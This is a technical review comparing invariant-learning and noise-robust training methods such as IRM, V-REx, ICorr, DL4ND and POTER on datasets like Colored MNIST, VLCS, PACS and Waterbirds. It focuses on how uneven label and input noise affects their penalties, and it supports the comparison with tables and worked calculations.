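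But diversity does not seem to be the reason for IRM's success. In the low-diversity version of Colored MNIST, δ is zero, so the environments contain no information about which feature is invariant. IRM still leads ERM by 7 points, so its penalty must help in some other way. On CelebA and Waterbirds, "high diversity" means a weaker spurious correlation, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge is only a proxy for diversity. The weaker correlation helps ERM more than IRM, and IRM's lead falls to 1 or 2 points.

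They suggest that practitioners estimate diversity before choosing a method. For each feature that an ERM network has learned, one can measure how much its correlation with the label varies between environments, then take the median over all features. The median was 0.45 for the most diverse version of Colored MNIST and 0.12 for the version with no diversity, so a low value may reflect only noise.

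### Varied environments also help ordinary training

More varied environments may not give invariant learning an advantage over ERM, because they can improve ERM too. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) argues that ERM approaches an invariant predictor when the training environments differ enough.

They start with a regression problem. A cause z₁ determines the outcome y through y = θz₁ + ε₁, and a spurious feature z₂ is a noisy copy of the outcome, z₂ = y + ε₂. If ε₁ has variance b and ε₂ has variance c, least squares gives these weights:

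z₁: θ · c/(b+c)

z₂: b/(b+c)

When c is much larger than b, the spurious feature is too noisy to be useful, and ERM relies almost entirely on the cause. In the simulation, b was 1, and c took the values 1 to 3 across three environments or 1 to 30 across thirty. The model trained on thirty environments came closer to the true relation.

ERM improves in this example because the spurious feature becomes less reliable on average, so the example doesn't show that the differences between environments were responsible. For pooled data, the weight on z₂ is b / (b + the average of c), which is 0.33 with three environments and 0.06 with thirty. The weight would also be 0.06 if c were 15.5 in every environment and there were no shift.

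Zheng and Teng also give two theorems that bound the share of environments in which a predictor is far from the ideal one. The bounds get tighter as the environments become more different. But they apply to any predictor regardless of training, including one that is far from ideal in every environment, so they can't be correct as stated.

The experiments on Colored MNIST with 25% label noise are more useful. In these, γ was fixed at 90% in the first environment and varied in the second. The table shows percent accuracy in the test environment, where the correlation between color and label reverses.

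| γ in the two environments | Average γ | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 80% | 85% | 28.3 ± 1.6 | 15.2 ± 2.6 | 28.0 ± 2.5 |
| 90% and 50% | 70% | 49.5 ± 0.9 | 57.4 ± 4.8 | 49.4 ± 2.2 |

ERM gains 21 points, but here too the average changed along with the difference. The digit's shape agrees with 75% of the recorded labels, so color predicts them better than shape does in the first row and worse in the second. That change alone would be expected to improve ERM.

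IRM gains twice as much and overtakes ERM, which suggests that its penalty benefits from a larger difference. V-REx does no better than ERM in either case. IRM's low score in the first row is surprising, since Qiao and Low found that IRM had a large lead with the same two values of γ. In that row, IRM scored about 85% and 82% on the training environments, close to what color alone would give, so the penalty evidently had little effect. The settings, or how they were chosen, may explain the conflict.

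*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that adding a third training environment with γ at 70% to Colored MNIST left a wide gap between the worst and the median environment for the methods tested. Adding one with γ at 20% instead, so that color mostly points to the wrong class, nearly closed the gap. The average γ is 80% in the first case and 63% in the second. Assuming the usual 25% noise, color is again a better predictor than shape in the first case and a worse one in the second.

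Datasets such as PACS may help ERM in the same way. A background or texture that predicts the label in photographs may not predict it in cartoons, so it may be less reliable in the pooled training data than in photographs alone. Qiao and Low suggest that a network trained on several environments would have to learn a different shortcut for each, and that the invariant features may then be easier to learn than all the shortcuts. They expect additional environments to encourage invariant features even under ERM, but did not test this.

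## Uneven and natural noise

Qiao and Low flipped labels at random, at the same rate in every environment. Noise in real datasets is rarely so even. When Wang and colleagues inspected VLCS, they found problems with almost none of the labels in one environment and more than half in another.

| Environment | Images | Labels with a problem | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 1,415 | 1 | under 0.1% |
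| VOC2007 | 3,376 | 479 | 14% |
| SUN09 | 3,286 | 1,402 | 43% |
| LabelMe | 2,659 | 1,589 | 60% |

The noise also varies by class. In LabelMe, 75% of the "person" labels have a problem, compared with 25% of the "bird" labels. This matters for IRM and V-REx because their penalties respond to differences between environments whatever the cause, including noise.

### Unequal noise in the inputs

Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) studied noise that blurs the inputs more in some environments than in others in *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*. For example, snow may cover part of a dog in one set of photographs, while water changes the look of its coat in another. Unlike label noise, this noise leaves the labels correct, but it affects the penalties in a similar way.

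They use a two-bit version of Colored MNIST from Kamath and colleagues (2021). Shape, color and label are each +1 or −1. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Color matches it 80% of the time in the first training environment and 75% in the second. A linear classifier outputs w₁ · shape + w₂ · color, and its loss is half the squared difference between the output and the label. The best classifier that ignores color has w₁ = 0.8 and a loss of 0.18 in every environment.

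Without input noise, V-REx finds this classifier, because a very large penalty leaves only classifiers with equal losses in the two environments, and this is the best of them. IRMv1 fails even without input noise, because its penalty is also zero for a classifier with w₁ = 0.63 and w₂ = 0.33, which has lower training losses (0.15 and 0.17). That classifier relies on color more than ERM, whose weight on color is 0.25.

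Jin and colleagues then add the same random number to both features of an example. The average square of this number, s, is 0.05 in the first environment and 0.03 in the second. The loss in an environment becomes

R = ½[1 + w₁² + w₂² + 1.6b·w₁w₂ − 1.6w₁ − 2b·w₂ + s(w₁ + w₂)²]

where b is the average product of color and label, 0.6 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. A classifier that uses only shape now has a higher loss where the noise is stronger, so V-REx penalizes it. The two losses are equal only if

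(w₁ + w₂)² = 10w₂(1 − 0.8w₁)

If w₂ is zero, w₁ must be zero too, so the only classifier that ignores color and avoids the penalty outputs zero for every input. The same is true for IRMv1.

Jin and colleagues conclude that with an infinite penalty, this constant predictor is the only solution for both methods. That is a mistake, because their equations also have solutions that use color. The next table gives the solutions with the lowest training loss, calculated from those equations. The last column is the loss on noise-free data where color is wrong 90% of the time.

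| Classifier | w₁ (shape) | w₂ (color) | Training losses | Loss on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.30 |
| IRMv1, infinite penalty | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.19, 0.22 | 0.61 |
| V-REx, infinite penalty | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.17, 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Shape only | 0.77 | 0 | 0.20, 0.19 | 0.18 |

The IRMv1 and V-REx solutions have no penalty and a lower ordinary loss than the constant predictor, so their total loss is lower at any penalty weight. In the paper's simulation, IRMv1 relied increasingly on color as the penalty weight grew, and switched to the constant predictor only at about 40 million. The switch is probably a numerical error. Jin and colleagues mention numerical problems in their V-REx simulation at extreme penalty weights.

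V-REx still fails to find the shape classifier, this time because ERM's losses are already almost equal across environments, which leaves V-REx little to correct. Color is more reliable in the first environment, which should lower ERM's loss there, but that environment also has more noise, which raises the loss by nearly the same amount.

Their own method, ICorr, compares something that the noise does not change:

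minimize Σₑ Rₑ(f) + λ · Var(ρ₁, …, ρₘ)

Here ρₑ is the average product of the label and the classifier's output in environment e, after subtracting the output's mean. This is a covariance, although it is called a correlation. Dividing by the spread of the output, as a true correlation does, would make it depend on the noise again. In the two-bit example, ρ is 0.8w₁ + b·w₂, which doesn't include the noise because the noise is unrelated to the label. Since b differs between the environments, ρ can be equal in both only if w₂ is zero, so ICorr finds the shape classifier in the last row.

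### ICorr on images

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on the standard Colored MNIST, with 25% of labels flipped in every environment. They added random noise only to the images in the second training environment. The table gives average accuracy (%) over 100 runs on test images without added noise.

| Noise in the second environment | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | Fishr | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
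| none | 27.1 | 67.5 | 69.0 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| variance 0.5 | 35.4 | 36.9 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| variance 1 | 35.6 | 31.2 | 33.0 | 27.0 | 44.2 |

Noise in one environment removes most of the advantage that IRMv1 and V-REx have on this dataset. ICorr holds up better, but its 53.7% accuracy is barely better than guessing, and individual runs range from 26.7% to 69.4%.

The two-bit example may not explain the drop, because a neural network, unlike the example's linear classifier, can detect whether an image is noisy and so tell which environment it came from. IRMv1 normally rules out a color classifier because the right confidence in color is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. A network that can identify the environment can use the right confidence in each, which makes the penalty zero. Its losses in the two environments then total 0.83, compared with 1.12 for a shape classifier.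 It can also satisfy V-REx by being less confident in the easier environment, which raises its total loss to 1.00. It can avoid ICorr's penalty in a similar way, which might be why ICorr's accuracy falls too. If this explanation is right, any visible difference between environments could weaken the penalties, and the environments in PACS or TerraIncognita are easy to tell apart.

On PACS and VLCS, Jin and colleagues added small amounts of noise that increased from one environment to the next. Averaging their scores over the four test environments gives these accuracies (%):

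| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | V-REx | GroupDRO | ICorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 87.0 | 85.7 | 87.8 | 87.3 | 89.5 |
| VLCS | 78.0 | 78.4 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 80.4 |

ICorr is about 2.4 points ahead of ERM on both datasets. The paper gives no error bars for these results, so the lead is suggestive at best. IRMv1 again did badly on sketches, scoring 73.1% against ERM's 83.4%.

They also report that ICorr's average accuracy was 0.7 to 1.3 points higher than ERM's on noisy versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. Average accuracy can hide a failure in the worst group, so these results give little information about reliance on spurious features.

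### When the rate of wrong labels differs

Unequal label noise causes a similar problem for IRMv1 and V-REx, and ICorr does not solve it. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong in one environment and 30% in the other, and that the classifier uses only shape. ERM would train it to give its answers a probability of 80%, since 20% of the labels are wrong on average. The losses would then be 0.36 and 0.64. This difference comes entirely from the label noise, but the penalties treat it like any other difference in loss.

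With the penalty weights set to 100 as in the earlier examples, minimizing each objective over the classifier's confidence gives:

| Method | Confidence in the true class |
|---|---|
| ERM | 80% |
| V-REx | 56% |
| IRMv1 | 50.4% |

In this case, the penalties do push the classifier close to a constant prediction. It would still pick the right class, but by such a narrow margin that a small influence from another feature could change its prediction.

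A network with enough capacity can also make the losses more equal by memorizing wrong labels in the noisier environment. With Qiao and Low's version of the objective, the V-REx gradient at the 80% starting point pushes toward those labels about 29 times as hard as the ERM gradient does. The penalty, which is supposed to limit memorization, would then encourage it in the environment that has most of the wrong labels.

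ICorr depends on the noise being unrelated to the label, which is never true of wrong labels. In the two-bit example, the average product of shape and recorded label would be 0.8 in the environment with 10% wrong labels and 0.4 in the one with 30%. If color follows the recorded label as before, ρ is equal in both environments only when

0.8w₁ + 0.6w₂ = 0.4w₁ + 0.5w₂

or w₂ = −4w₁. The best classifier of this form has w₁ = −0.11 and w₂ = 0.45. It relies mostly on color and counts the shape as evidence for the wrong class. None of these calculations for unequal label noise appear in the paper, which keeps the relation between shape and label the same in every environment.

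An earlier method, LipIRM (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, AAAI 2022), also tries to handle data of uneven quality. According to Jin and colleagues, it adds Lipschitz regularization, which limits how sharply a network's output can change with its input, to reduce the influence of low-quality examples and environments.

In practice, the damage from unequal label noise may be limited. V-REx scored about the same as ERM on VLCS, despite its very unequal noise rates. One possible reason is that a modest penalty weight does little harm. Another is that many of the problem labels in VLCS are incomplete rather than flipped. For example, a photograph of a person next to a car may be labeled only "person", and a network can still learn from that label.

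### Hard environments that look like noise

Another approach is to try to find and correct wrong labels rather than rely on a penalty to limit their effect. Most methods for this rely on the observation that networks usually fit correct labels earlier than wrong ones. An example whose loss is still high after some training may therefore be mislabeled, so the method removes it, gives it less weight or changes its label.

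With several environments, a high loss can also mean that the example comes from an environment that is harder to learn. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two images labeled "dog". A correctly labeled dog in an unusual style has a loss of 0.67, while an image that does not show a dog has a loss of 0.65, so no threshold on the loss could keep the first and reject the second.

They saw the same problem when they ran UNICON, a method that selects examples it classifies as clean, on VLCS. Most of the examples it selected came from LabelMe, and it treated most of SUN09 as noise, even though by their own count LabelMe has the larger share of problem labels.

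Discarding every doubtful example would not be a good solution either. On rotated MNIST digits, where each angle was an environment, many images of the right digit at another angle were as far from the class's average features as images of a different digit at the same angle. More than 20% of the examples that determined a simple classifier's boundary lay in this overlap.

At the ICLR conference in 2026, Wang and colleagues presented a method called DL4ND (Domain Labels for Noise Detection), which uses the environment labels to find wrong labels. It works as follows:

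1. Train the network briefly, with ERM or any other method.
2. Divide the training examples into a low-loss and a high-loss cluster, and assume that the labels in the low-loss cluster are correct.
3. Average the features of the low-loss examples for each class in each environment.
4. Compare each high-loss example with the averages from the other environments, and give it the class of the nearest one. This may be the label it already had.
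5. Continue training with the new labels.

The fourth step is the important one. Suppose a photograph of another tawny animal is mislabeled "lion". Its color resembles that of lions in other photographs, so a comparison within that environment may confirm the wrong label. Pencil sketches of lions lack that color, so a comparison with them has to rely more on shape. DL4ND thus applies the idea behind invariant learning, that a trustworthy feature should work in every environment, to the labels instead of the classifier.

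Comparing across environments seems to correct labels more accurately than comparing within one. When 40% of the labels in TerraIncognita were wrong, 74.3% of the labels changed by cross-environment comparison were correct afterward, against 64.3% for comparison within an environment. On the rotated digits, with 30% of labels wrong, DL4ND raised the share of correct labels to 98.1%, and accuracy at a new angle rose from 87.9% to 97.8%.

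### DL4ND compared with V-REx

The paper's appendix has V-REx scores with and without DL4ND, but none for IRM. The table shows accuracy (%) on new environments for two datasets with natural noise, VLCS and the microscope images in CHAMMI-CP. ELR, DISC and PLM are other methods for learning with noisy labels.

| Method | VLCS | CHAMMI-CP |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 84.6 | 42.5 |
| V-REx | 84.4 | 44.8 |
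| DL4ND | 86.8 | 46.0 |
| V-REx with DL4ND | 87.0 | 46.7 |
| ERM++ | 86.6 | 44.6 |
| ERM++ with DL4ND | 89.0 | 44.3 |
| UNICON | 84.0 | 42.0 |
| ELR | 82.3 | 43.6 |
| DISC | 82.5 | 41.3 |
| PLM | 82.6 | 44.4 |

DL4ND beats V-REx on both datasets, by 2.4 and 1.2 points. Adding V-REx after DL4ND has changed the labels helps by only 0.2 and 0.7 points, whereas V-REx alone gained 2.3 points over ERM on CHAMMI-CP. The gain may shrink because some of it came from robustness to wrong labels that DL4ND has already fixed. That would be a rare sign of useful noise robustness on real data, but without error bars, the difference could easily be due to chance.

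The other methods for noisy labels do worse than V-REx on both datasets and worse than ERM on VLCS. In another test, adding UNICON to a strong combination of generalization methods lowered accuracy on new VLCS environments from 87.7% to 82.8%. Selecting examples separately within each environment brought it back only to 86.8%. Handling noise directly can therefore be worse than ignoring it if the method treats unusual examples as mislabeled.

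ERM++ is not designed to handle wrong labels, yet it matches DL4ND on VLCS. As in Lu and Wang's experiments, a better training procedure helps about as much as a method designed for noise. Combining ERM++ with DL4ND gives the best VLCS score in the table, but on CHAMMI-CP the combination does slightly worse than ERM++ alone.

The benefit of comparing across environments also depends on the dataset. When Wang and colleagues replaced these comparisons with ones within each environment, accuracy on new VLCS environments fell by about one percentage point. Accuracy on new CHAMMI-CP environments rose from 47.3% to 49.0% with one base method and from 44.3% to 47.3% with another, while accuracy on familiar environments fell. CHAMMI-CP's environments are repetitions of an experiment in the same laboratory, so they are much more alike than paintings and photographs. Comparing across them probably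 does less to expose a spurious feature.

On PACS, which also contains natural noise, DL4ND raised accuracy on new environments from 85.3% to 88.8% with the SAGM method, and from 89.2% to 90.1% with ERM++. With 600 or 1,000 steps in the first training stage, the gain for SAGM was more than 3 points, but with 300 steps accuracy was slightly lower than without DL4ND. The network presumably needs some training before its losses and features are informative about the labels.

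The largest gains came from injected noise. With 60% of the OfficeHome labels flipped uniformly at random, DL4ND improved accuracy on new environments by 9 to 12 points. Wang and colleagues also swapped labels between classes that people might confuse, such as pencils and pens, or coyotes and raccoons. The next table gives accuracy (%) on new environments when they changed 40% of the labels this way.

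| Dataset | ERM | ERM with DL4ND | ERM++ | ERM++ with DL4ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeHome | 46.6 | 54.1 | 52.3 | 56.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 33.8 | 37.2 | 30.6 | 37.5 |

DL4ND recovers about a fifth of the accuracy that ERM++ loses to noise on OfficeHome and two fifths on TerraIncognita. At a noise rate of 20%, DL4ND still raised ERM++'s accuracy on OfficeHome but lowered it on TerraIncognita from 45.0% to 43.2%. Changing labels introduces errors as well as removing them, so it is riskier when most labels are already right.

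### Class names as a reference

*A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* looks for a reference outside the training data. CLIP's text encoder turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into a list of numbers, which becomes the anchor for that class. The network learns to map the features of each image close to the anchor of its recorded class. An image that stays far from its anchor gets less weight in training:

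wᵢ = exp(τ·cᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·cⱼ)

Here cᵢ measures how closely the mapped features of image i align with its anchor, and τ sets how sharply the weights differ. If a photograph of a guitar has the label "dog", its features should match the "dog" anchor poorly, so it should get a lower weight. This can fail if the network memorizes the label, because training also pulls mislabeled images toward the wrong anchor.

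The paper tested this method only with uniform noise. With 25% of labels wrong, the method scored 82.1% on PACS and 65.2% on OfficeHome, at least 8 points above the invariance penalties IRM and V-REx on both datasets.

The anchors account for little of the gain. Removing them lowered accuracy by between 0.1 points on OfficeHome and 2.2 points on SVIRO, and weighting all images equally lowered it by 0.3 to 2.4 points. The method also makes its predictions with an average of the network's weights over training, which may well explain more of the gain. Lu and Wang's version of ERM++, which doesn't use class names, scored slightly higher on both PACS and OfficeHome at the same noise rate. These experiments need ERM with weight averaging as a baseline to show how much the treatment of noise contributes.

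### Wrong labels in the minority groups

A small number of wrong labels can do great damage if they are concentrated in the minority groups. In the argument behind Theorem 4.2, the spurious and invariant classifiers differ only in which minority examples they have to memorize. The number for the spurious classifier minus the number for the invariant one is

n_min(1 − 2η_min)

where n_min is the number of minority examples and η_min is the noise rate among them. The noise rate in the majority has no effect on it. With 990 majority and 10 minority examples, five wrong labels in the minority remove the invariant classifier's whole advantage, which would take about 500 wrong labels if the noise were uniform.

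Above 50%, the difference becomes negative, and the spurious classifier has fewer examples to memorize. The 240 minority images in Waterbirds are 5% of the training set. If 60% of them have wrong labels, only 3% of all labels are wrong, but the background matches the recorded label in 98.0% of images and the bird in 97.0%. ERM would then rely on the background rather than the bird even with unlimited data, as it relies on color in standard Colored MNIST.

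Jo and colleagues tested this situation by flipping labels only in the minority groups of Waterbirds and CelebA. They compared their method, POTER, with KNN-RAD (Stromberg and colleagues, 2024), which corrects each label using the labels of similar images and then retrains the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Noise rate in the minority groups | KNN-RAD, Waterbirds | POTER, Waterbirds | KNN-RAD, CelebA | POTER, CelebA |
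|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.1 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 90.6 |
| 30% | 72.6 | 86.4 | 73.3 | 87.6 |
| 50% | 17.9 | 82.4 | 73.0 | 87.2 |
| 60% | 7.5 | 78.3 | 63.7 | 84.8 |

At a noise rate of 50%, about 120 Waterbirds labels are wrong and KNN-RAD gets 17.9%. When Jo and colleagues flipped 30% of all the labels at random, about 1,400, KNN-RAD still got 68.9%. The images most similar to a waterbird on land are probably other birds on land, most of which are landbirds. If the few other waterbirds on land are mislabeled too, their labels can't outnumber those of the landbirds.

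POTER avoids this by comparing the training images with a reference set of validation images whose labels and groups are known. In this experiment, the Waterbirds reference set contained only the two minority groups, and the CelebA reference set contained blond men and non-blond women. POTER calculates the smallest total change in features needed to turn the distribution of training images into that of the reference images with the same label. It scores each training image by how much this total would rise if the image counted for more, then trains an ordinary network, giving each image a weight that shrinks exponentially as its score rises.

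If a landbird on land is mislabeled "waterbird", POTER compares it with reference images of real waterbirds on land and gives it a low weight because its features are far from theirs. A typical waterbird on water also gets a low weight, because its background is so different from the reference images. The weights therefore reduce the influence of both wrong labels and the spurious correlation.

Much of this success depends on information that IRM and V-REx don't use in training. The Waterbirds reference set has 599 correctly labeled images, more than twice the number of minority images in the training set. Without such a reference set, no method could tell from a group's labels that more than half of them are wrong. POTER tolerates some imperfection in the reference set. Without added noise in the training labels, its worst-group accuracy was still 89.8% with about 60 reference images, and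 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were wrong. Jo and colleagues did not report a test with errors in both the training and reference sets, which a practitioner would probably face if the same people had labeled them.

They did not include IRM or V-REx in the comparison either, but there is little reason to expect their penalties to help with this kind of noise. If each group is its own environment, a classifier that recognizes every bird correctly has a low loss in the two majority groups and a high loss in the two noisy minority groups. V-REx would penalize this difference heavily. A classifier that relies on the background would have a smaller difference, because at a noise rate of 60% the background predicts most of the recorded minority labels correctly.
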